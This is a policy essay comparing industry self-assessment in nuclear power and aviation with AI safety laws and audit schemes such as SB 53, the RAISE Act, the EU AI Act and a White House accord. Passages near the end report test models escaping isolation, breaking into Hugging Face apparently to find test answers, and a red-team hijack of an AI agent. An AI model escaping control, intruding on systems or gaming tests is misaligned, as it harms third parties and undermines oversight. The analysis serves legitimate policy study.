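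About every two years, a team from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) visits each nuclear plant for a couple of weeks. The team includes engineers from other companies' plants, who know what a well-run control room looks like and are hard to fool. They watch the operators at work, and INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It reports the result directly to the company's chief executive. INPO has also disclosed the ratings at an annual meeting of the companies' chief executives, so the head of a poorly rated plant has to face peers who know its rating. The industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

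The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explained why competitors would submit to this. After Three Mile Island they believed that another serious accident at any plant could close them all, so each had a stake in how safely the worst plants were run. Rees also stressed the role of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which keeps inspectors at every plant and can shut a reactor down. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO had been complaining about the plant for years, but the company's directors did not act until after the NRC's order, when INPO sent them a scathing assessment of the company's management. The president and the chairman soon left.

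The industry's record since then is good. The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and now usually has none or one. Over the same period, reactors went from producing less than 60 percent of their potential output to around 90 percent. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, since the regulator also tightened its rules after 1979 and companies had a strong financial reason to keep their reactors running.

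Critics object most to the secrecy. INPO doesn't publish its reports, arguing that plants will be franker if neighbours and journalists can't read them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold its copies. People who live near a plant therefore can't find out how its peers rate it. The secrecy also makes it hard to judge how good INPO's inspections are.

INPO has missed serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years despite visits by INPO and inspections by the NRC, which had also let the plant postpone a check of the lid by several weeks. In 2006 the owner paid $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the NRC, and juries convicted two people who had worked at the plant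 of concealing information or making false statements. Prosecutors could bring these cases because records and photographs contradicted what the plant had told the NRC about its earlier inspections.

The chemical industry tried something similar after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Its American trade association required members to follow a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care, but for years the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalties. A 2000 study by Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. Some heavy polluters seem to have joined for the reputation. Nuclear operators could not do that as easily, because an engineer from a rival plant would inspect their control room within two years and the NRC already had inspectors on site.

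## AI rules that rely on developers' own assessments

Frontier developers wrote safety rules for themselves before any government required it. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish one. Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care code, these early frameworks had no inspections and no penalties for companies that broke their commitments. California, New York and the European Union now require such frameworks by law, but they leave most of the judgements to the developers.

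### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). Most of its duties apply to large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or help cause over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A large developer has five main duties.

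1. Publish a safety framework. It must describe how the developer sets the thresholds at which it would consider a model dangerous, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it uses outside assessors.
2. Follow the framework and review it every year. If the developer changes it materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.
3. Publish a report with each new model, no later than the release. The report summarises the developer's risk assessments, their results, and how far outsiders took part.
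4. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models inside the company, normally every three months.
5. Report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

The developer chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results. If its threshold for help with biological weapons is too high, a dangerous model can stay below it and trigger no extra safeguards. Boeing had similar influence through the hazard classification, but FAA staff could dispute its rating. SB 53 gives no California official the power to reject a threshold. It requires developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors, but not to use them.

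A developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine, which makes its promises enforceable but gives it a reason to keep them vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misbehaviour by any such model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. A court would have to settle what OpenAI meant, and OpenAI can change that wording before its next release.

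The state sees very little of the evidence behind developers' assessments. The quarterly reports are summaries, and SB 53 gives officials no right to test a model or examine a developer's records. The attorney general can still use his general investigative powers after something has gone wrong. He did so at the end of September 2026, when he subpoenaed OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). The public sees even less, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the emergency office must publish yearly figures that do not identify the companies.

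SB 53's strongest provisions protect whistleblowers, though they are oddly narrow. The text the California Legislature passed bars retaliation against staff who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give whistleblowers monthly updates on what is being done about their complaints. Boeing's unit members often waited about a year for the FAA to settle their complaints.

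These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law covers other staff, but it mainly protects people who report illegal conduct. An engineer outside those roles who thinks a model is dangerous but cannot point to a broken rule may have little protection. Boeing's discussion of MCAS in June 2016 ended because there was no "real requirement violation."

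Legislators weakened the bill shortly before passing it. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made the internal-use assessments confidential, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, linked the changes to lobbying by technology companies.

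### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 went further than California's law. It barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and required them to publish their test procedures in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her. She signed a replacement in March 2026.

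New York's final text (New York State Senate, 2026) copies California's definitions and its rules on frameworks and model reports. It drops the ban on unsafe releases and the duty to make tests repeatable. Dropping the duty was probably more serious, because repeatable tests are what make self-certification workable for cars.

New York improved on California's law in other ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has happened. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can write further rules, including new reporting requirements. Large developers must register every two years and share the office's costs. They therefore pay for their own oversight without choosing who does it, as with the central pool that funded Gujarat's pollution audits.

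The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In November 2026 she announced a unit to enforce the law, a week after the new office opened its registration portal. The unit was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general law protects workers who report illegal conduct or a substantial danger to public health or safety. A bill introduced in May 2026 would set minimum standards for the frameworks (New York State Senate, 2026).

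### Federal efforts to override the states

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that six months later states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. Illinois has since joined California and New York in passing a law on frontier models (American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)).

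Congress is a bigger threat to these laws. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The bill would replace those laws with federal duties, some stricter than the states'. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) described Congress as unlikely to pass a sweeping AI law that year. The attorneys general of 36 states had already written to Congress in November 2025 to oppose an earlier attempt at preemption, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

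### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, separately from products built with AI. Its strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them in August 2026.

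The act gives little detail, so the Commission asked independent experts to draft a code of practice, which was published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the act. Companies that refuse must still meet the act's requirements and find another way to show that they do.

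Under the code, the developer still writes its own safety framework and defines its own levels of risk. But it must send the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, along with a report on each model, due by the model's release, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also bring in independent outside assessors, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. These exceptions could be broad, because few organisations can test the newest models and the developer makes the first judgement about whether one is qualified.

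The AI Office can go further than any official in California or New York. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and seek access to the source code. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

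Europe's main constraint is likely to be staff. In 2025 the AI Office had roughly 125 people to supervise every general-purpose model sold in the EU, handle research funding and work on the rest of the AI Act. Like the FAA, it has to compete for staff with the better-paying companies it oversees.

### Internal control for high-risk systems

The other European route covers AI systems that the act calls high-risk, which serve specific sensitive purposes such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets a loan, marking exams or helping the police. Most providers of these systems assess themselves, without a notified body, under a procedure called internal control. The provider confirms that its quality system meets the act's requirements, examines its technical documents and checks that the product matches them. It then signs a declaration of conformity that names the person signing. It also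 puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database.

Outside assessors play a small part. A provider of biometric systems, such as face recognition, needs an assessment from a notified body if it has not fully followed official standards. AI in a product such as a medical device follows that product's approval rules. The EU tightened the rules for medical devices after the French breast implant fraud.

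The law lists the uses that count as high-risk, so this route depends less on the provider's opinion than SB 53 does. But a provider can decide that its system is not high-risk in practice, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task, though it must record its reasoning. The provider also judges whether the risk that remains after its precautions is acceptable. As with Boeing's rating of MCAS, the company's judgement helps determine how much scrutiny it gets.

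National authorities can later demand the documents and training data and, under certain conditions, the source code. These duties were to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the official standards were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates: December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

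The table sets out who does what under the four regimes.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU general-purpose models | EU internal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the danger thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer, who must justify them to the AI Office | The law lists the uses, and the provider judges the remaining risk |
| Tests | Developer | Developer | Developer, usually with an outside assessor under the code | Provider |
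| Signs | Developer, in its own name | Developer, in its own name | Developer, in its own name | A named person, for the provider |
| What the government receives | Summaries of internal-use risks, and incident reports within 15 days | The same summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and ownership details | The framework, model reports, and incident reports within 2 to 15 days under the code | A database entry and incident reports |
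| What it may inspect | Nothing under the law itself | Nothing under the law itself, though the new office can add reporting rules | Documents and the model | Documents, data and sometimes source code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same for most breaches |
| Protection for staff who report problems | Strong, but only for staff who handle risk | General state law | EU whistleblower law, which includes contractors | EU whistleblower law, which includes contractors |

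### The federal testing framework

The US has no federal law on frontier models, but the government tests some of them. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which tells agencies to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

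Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The general release may come later. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to EY. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval, so a developer can legally decline to take part.

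This arrangement lets the government set the threshold itself, which no official does under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. NSA staff do not depend on developers for their pay, and they know hacking methods that developers may not. If they find that a model is more dangerous than its developer believed, the government learns this before most potential attackers can use the model.

It still falls well short of an independent check on safety. The tests cover cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon could escape review. The order also gives the government access to the model without requiring the developer to hand over its own test results, so a result like that of Boeing's ten-second test could stay in the company's files. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major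 developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to identify the risks.

Outsiders also can't judge how well the testing works. The White House has said it will keep the framework secret, according to AI policy consultant De Mooy in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). De Mooy adds that the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing group, to stop publishing its assessments. The government's technical capacity is also unclear. Trump told officials to hire more cybersecurity specialists through the federal Tech Force, which had brought in only 10 people when he signed the order (Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026)).

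The scheme may be less voluntary than it looks. In the summer of 2026 the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days, and for two weeks OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved users. De Mooy suspects that developers cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. This gives the government real power over releases, but no published standard governs its use, and outsiders can't tell whether an official stopped a model for good reasons or let a dangerous one through.

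### How developers' own assessments have performed

Nobody has a full count of developers' assessments, so there is no error rate comparable to the audit board's. Most of the cases that become public are failures, which makes the record look worse than it is, but they still show several ways self-assessment can go wrong.

Developers have loosened their frameworks under competitive pressure. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to say so publicly and to remain more protective than the rival. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise, made in its first framework, to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate. It argued that stopping alone while less careful companies carried on would not make the world safer. Its new framework put more weight on regular public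 risk reports.

Anthropic may be right about the effects of pausing alone. But a rule is of little use if the company can withdraw it when following it becomes expensive, and a pause was always going to be expensive. SB 53 allows a developer to make such a change if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. Despite its influence, Boeing could not have amended the FAA's rule against single points of failure just because Airbus was ahead.

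Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report, a short model card, about three weeks later. Google said that the first release had been experimental. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing it of breaking the commitments it had made at Seoul. SB 53 now requires the safety report to be published no later than the release. But the law exempts access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model, and a company might claim that an experimental public release counts as evaluation.

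In 2025 an outside test by CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers first thought other protections made these harmless, but CAISI's staff combined the flaws with another known weakness of AI agents and took over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

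The engineers were honest and knew the product far better than CAISI did, but they mistakenly judged each flaw separately, much as Boeing had assessed the MCAS software separately from the cockpit alarms. The case is good evidence for outside testing. It also supports the view that developers will act on a credible report, at least when the fix is easy.

The most serious cases came in 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that models under test had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases of its models accessing other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In the largest incident, in July, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers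 to the test, and they accessed five customer datasets.

The public first heard of the break-in from the victim, Hugging Face, which announced it on 16 July. OpenAI identified its models as the cause on 21 July (KQED; Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI had isolated the models as a precaution, but the isolation failed during the work meant to measure the danger. According to California's complaint, the intrusion lasted about two and a half days, which suggests that OpenAI's monitoring was either slow or directed at the wrong things.

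*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the law's definition of a critical safety incident, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which has thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

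New York copied the definition, so its 72-hour deadline would not have applied either, unless the new office had already written broader rules. The EU's code does better here because it asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. A near miss, such as the Lion Air flight that landed safely the day before the first crash, is valuable because it can reveal a danger before anyone dies.

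In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. The suit seeks $2,500 per violation by each defendant, the surrender of profits from the practices, and court orders to change those practices.

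These are allegations, and the two counts may use different definitions. If the allegations are true, OpenAI told the public about roughly a third of the incidents, and the rest came out because the state investigated. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since July. The other companies' disclosures support the first point, but an industry-wide problem is a weak reason to let the industry assess itself.

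### Why developers prefer to assess themselves

The best argument for self-assessment is the one the FAA used for delegation, that the companies have the experts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes SB 53 as trusting developers to design their own precautions while the government verifies their claims. It presents the law mainly as a way of gathering evidence for better rules later. The later jobs of two of the report's writers illustrate how small the pool of experts is. One has joined Anthropic, and the other has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' reports.

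Developers release new models every few months, so a detailed rule about testing could be obsolete before it took effect. There is also no agreed standard for how safe a model should be, so a company can reasonably say that nobody else yet has a better test to impose. These are good reasons not to write exact tests into a statute, but they don't justify keeping officials from watching the developer's tests or seeing the full results.

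Another concern is that disclosure could reveal trade secrets. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a different Californian law, which requires companies to describe their training data, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). A published account of how a model failed a weapons test could also help someone misuse the model. Both concerns are about publication, and a government can receive a document without publishing it, as the FAA does with aircraft makers' designs.

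Developers also dislike having to follow different rules in each state. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements in place of its own rules. But Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, arguing that it would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by doing less. Companies that already published frameworks had little to lose from a law that required everyone to have one.

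### How the AI rules compare with the FAA's system

The FAA had the legal authority to decide which approvals to keep rather than delegate, though it often lacked the information to decide well. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the developer chooses both the dangers to test for and the tests. Under the federal framework, the government picks the test, but the developer decides whether to take it. Only the EU's AI Office can both choose what to examine and require the examination.

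Whoever signs a frontier developer's assessment is also less independent than Boeing's unit members, who had a legal duty to the FAA. Nobody inside a frontier developer has a comparable duty to a government. SB 53 gives risk staff a right to warn the attorney general but does not require them to. Despite their duty, the unit members who knew of the ten-second test did not tell the FAA. It seems optimistic to expect more warnings from employees who have no such duty, though better protection from retaliation should help somewhat.

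Governments can also check less of AI developers' work than the FAA could check of Boeing's. California and New York routinely receive only summaries, which left out so much about MCAS. FAA staff joined many of the MAX's test flights, but no state official attends the tests of a new AI model. A Californian official who doubted a summary would need the attorney general to open an investigation.

SB 53 is better than the aviation rules in force in 2016 in two ways. Outside researchers can read each developer's framework and model reports, whereas Boeing's safety assessments were confidential. SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer might well break that rule by leaving its worst test result out of a published summary, though Boeing apparently broke no rule by not disclosing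 its ten-second result.

Fines are much lower in the American states. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns in less than half an hour. An attorney general could claim several violations at once, but even 20 at the maximum would come to one-thousandth of that revenue. The EU could fine a company with €20 billion in revenue up to €600 million. By Becker's reasoning, the EU's fine can deter a company that has a fair chance of escaping notice. If breaking the rule brought a profitable release forward by even a day, California's fine would hardly deter a company that was certain to be caught.

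The FAA's strongest powers over Boeing were withholding a certificate, grounding the fleet and capping production, rather than issuing fines. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets officials stop a release or withdraw a model, so they would have to ask a court, as Bonta has, or rely on the federal government. The European Commission has been able to order a withdrawal in Europe only since August 2026, and it would be using that power against companies whose models European firms and governments already depend on.

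## Proposals for outside auditors of AI developers

Several state bills would have made frontier developers hire outside auditors. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits. SB 53 had a similar requirement, starting in 2030, but legislators removed it before passing the bill in 2025. An early draft of New York's RAISE Act also required audits, but the final act does not. In 2026, six large American companies promised the president that they would hire auditors.

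### The four layers of the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for all AI. Elon Musk's SpaceX owns xAI, so later statements list SpaceX instead. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign. The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the wording.

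1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, both during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They must also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, as models from three of the signatories had recently done in tests.
2. An internal team. It checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
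3. An external auditor or evaluator. This outsider independently assesses whether the same controls work.
4. A committee of independent directors. It receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

Large American companies already check their accounts in much the same way. Managers design the controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm audits the accounts, and an audit committee of the board supervises both sets of auditors. Directors and lawyers therefore know how to run such a system. Its main benefit is that bad news can reach the board without passing through the managers whose project it would delay. The chief engineer who approved the MCAS redesign at Boeing did not know that the software used one sensor or that a test pilot had struggled with it. An internal auditor who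 reported directly to Boeing's directors would have had a reason to ask about both.

The accord copies financial auditing's arrangements inside the company but leaves out most of the outside rules and oversight that support them. Since 2002, American law has required the audit committee to hire the outside auditor, while the accord's committee only has to receive the auditor's reports, so executives can still choose the auditor. Financial auditors also compare the accounts with standards that the company did not write, and the federal audit board inspects the auditors.

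The board committee is also only as independent as the board. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace any director. Since 2024, OpenAI has had a safety committee of directors that can delay a release, and it was in place when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, people inside OpenAI had already seen the danger, and a rule about who must act on a warning would have helped more than another team to look for it.

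### Controls that work "as intended"

Under the accord, the external auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This is a narrower question than whether the model is safe, or even whether the controls are good enough.

MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do on both 737 MAX flights that crashed. An auditor who had checked the software against its requirements would probably have passed it, because the fault was in the requirements. TÜV Rheinland's approval of PIP's procedures had a similar limit.

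Suppose a developer's control is a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, and the company has decided the filter should stop 95 percent of them. If the auditor finds that the filter stops 96 percent, it is operating as intended. This finding does not establish whether 95 percent is enough, a judgment the company made when it set the target.

An auditor can at least answer this narrow question. Without an agreed standard for how safe a frontier model should be, an auditor's judgment of overall safety would be mostly opinion. Checking that a company does what it claims is still useful. OpenAI had isolated the models that broke into Hugging Face, and an outsider who tried to escape the isolated environment beforehand might have found the flaw.

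### The dates agreed in December

The September accord had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company committed to.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the internal team, sign up an outside auditor, and say what technical controls it plans and when they will be ready |
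| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic standards for those controls, and try to convene the board committee to check that the company is keeping its promises |

The companies must also draft cybersecurity and biosecurity plans by the end of December, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

The deadline for hiring an auditor comes, a little oddly, a month before the deadline for having any standards for the auditor to apply. An auditor hired early could help a company write better standards, but would then be assessing its own advice. After Enron, Congress restricted this in accounting by barring auditors from designing their clients' financial systems.

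The companies will write the standards themselves and have agreed to meet regularly to work out shared ones. They now communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Accountants also wrote their own auditing standards until 2002, when Congress made a new audit board responsible for the standards for listed companies.

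### What the accord leaves out

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree a scope too narrow to cover the main risks, and customers could mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

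Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from rules that kept out firms without accreditation. But the criticism doesn't depend on her motives, and a competitor makes a similar one. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from rivals who undercut them. Pollution auditors in Gujarat faced the same undercutting.

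Independence will be hard to define, because the obvious candidates for the work already have ties to the companies. Ernst & Young audits the accounts of both Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its American firm's advice for directors, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), encourages more active oversight of AI. If the firm also sold safety audits to those two clients, an unwelcome safety report could put its much larger fees for auditing their accounts at risk. Enron similarly paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting.

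The accord also sets no date for finishing the audit, as Stan notes, so a company that signs a contract on 31 December has met the deadline even if the audit is never completed. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and no one has to publish them or send them to the government. If an auditor found a serious fault and the board chose not to fix it, the public would know only that the company had hired an auditor. Faisal adds that the companies "will aim" to meet their commitments, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" their controls are supposed to monitor.

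There are no penalties either. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as continued self-regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The signatories left open turning the measures into law.

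Other laws may make the promises partly enforceable. Under California's SB 53, a company that copies its accord promises into its safety framework could be fined for breaking them, because the law makes that framework enforceable. Vague wording would reduce the risk of a fine.

Federal prosecutors may also encourage outside audits. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that, on the same day as the December meeting, the Justice Department announced guidance for judging the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. Officials singled out independent testing. Prosecutors weigh such programmes when they decide whether to charge a company and what to demand in a settlement. Boeing's weak anti-fraud programme led the department to find that the company had broken its 2021 agreement. The guidance gives developers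 a reason to hire a serious auditor, but only if they expect that prosecutors may investigate them.

### Licensed private verifiers

Other proposals would have a government license auditors before any company could hire them. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out an early version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government sets a target outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that have shown they can achieve it. These regulators write the detailed rules and compete for clients. AI companies must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of their choice, and the government oversees the regulators instead of the companies.

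Hadfield and Clark recognized that private regulators might compete by being lenient. They proposed that a regulator whose clients kept missing the target should lose its licence. This works better where accidents are more frequent. A government can soon judge a regulator of delivery robots by counting collisions. It might learn nothing for a decade from counting catastrophes caused by frontier models, and the first one could be very severe.

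Later versions usually call the licensed firms independent verification organisations and make joining voluntary for developers. Some versions offer developers legal protection as an incentive to join. California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, is the best-known bill of this type.

- Who licenses. In the original text, the attorney general would designate private organisations for three years at a time, after examining each one's plan for assessing AI systems.
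- What the developer gains. Certification would give the developer a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage.
- Who can withdraw approval. The organisation could decertify a system. The attorney general could revoke the organisation's designation if, for example, it ignored its own plan, lost its independence from the industry, fell behind the technology, or certified a system that went on to cause major harm.

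SB 813 stalled in the California Senate Appropriations Committee in May 2025 and never reached a floor vote. Legislators in other states, including Ohio and Virginia, proposed similar bills for 2026. California adopted neither compulsory audits for frontier developers nor voluntary audits with a legal reward, and instead required companies to publish their own rules.

The legal protection is the most controversial part. Its defenders argue that courts haven't settled what reasonable care means for an AI model, so a developer can't know in advance whether it has done enough. A certificate would give it a clear target, and that certainty might be worth the cost of meeting a strict standard. An American company has little other reason to let a licensed outside auditor examine its unreleased models.

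A developer that can choose its verifier and gains legal immunity by passing has a strong reason to choose a lenient one. Injured people would bear the losses if the model then caused harm. The women with PIP implants could at least sue the certifier, TÜV, after PIP went bankrupt, but a person harmed by a certified model might find that the certificate protected the developer and that the verifier had little money to pay damages.

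Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a partial fix in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers that opted in to certification by government-licensed private bodies would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. If the government revoked a body's licence for overlooking violations, the developers it had certified would lose this protection. Developers, who usually benefit from a lax verifier, would then have a reason to avoid one.

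This is the best idea in the licensing proposals, but it relies on the government to revoke a licence that several of the country's most valuable companies depend on. After the crashes, the FAA renewed Boeing's delegation for shorter terms but never fully withdrew it. A regulator is more likely to use a penalty it can apply in small steps.

Licensing verifiers reduces the government's work, because an agency that oversees five verifiers needs fewer experts than one that examines every model. The agency can also compare the verifiers with each other. However, the FAA's Seattle office had 45 people to supervise a single company unit and still did it badly. The European Union's experience with notified bodies is more encouraging, because joint inspections by experts from several countries made it harder for weak assessors to qualify.

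### How much an auditor gets to see

Researchers have paid more attention to what auditors can see than to who hires them. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model requests and read its answers. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the calculations behind an answer or retrain the model to see what it is capable of. "Outside-the-box" access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, internal test results and the staff who built it.

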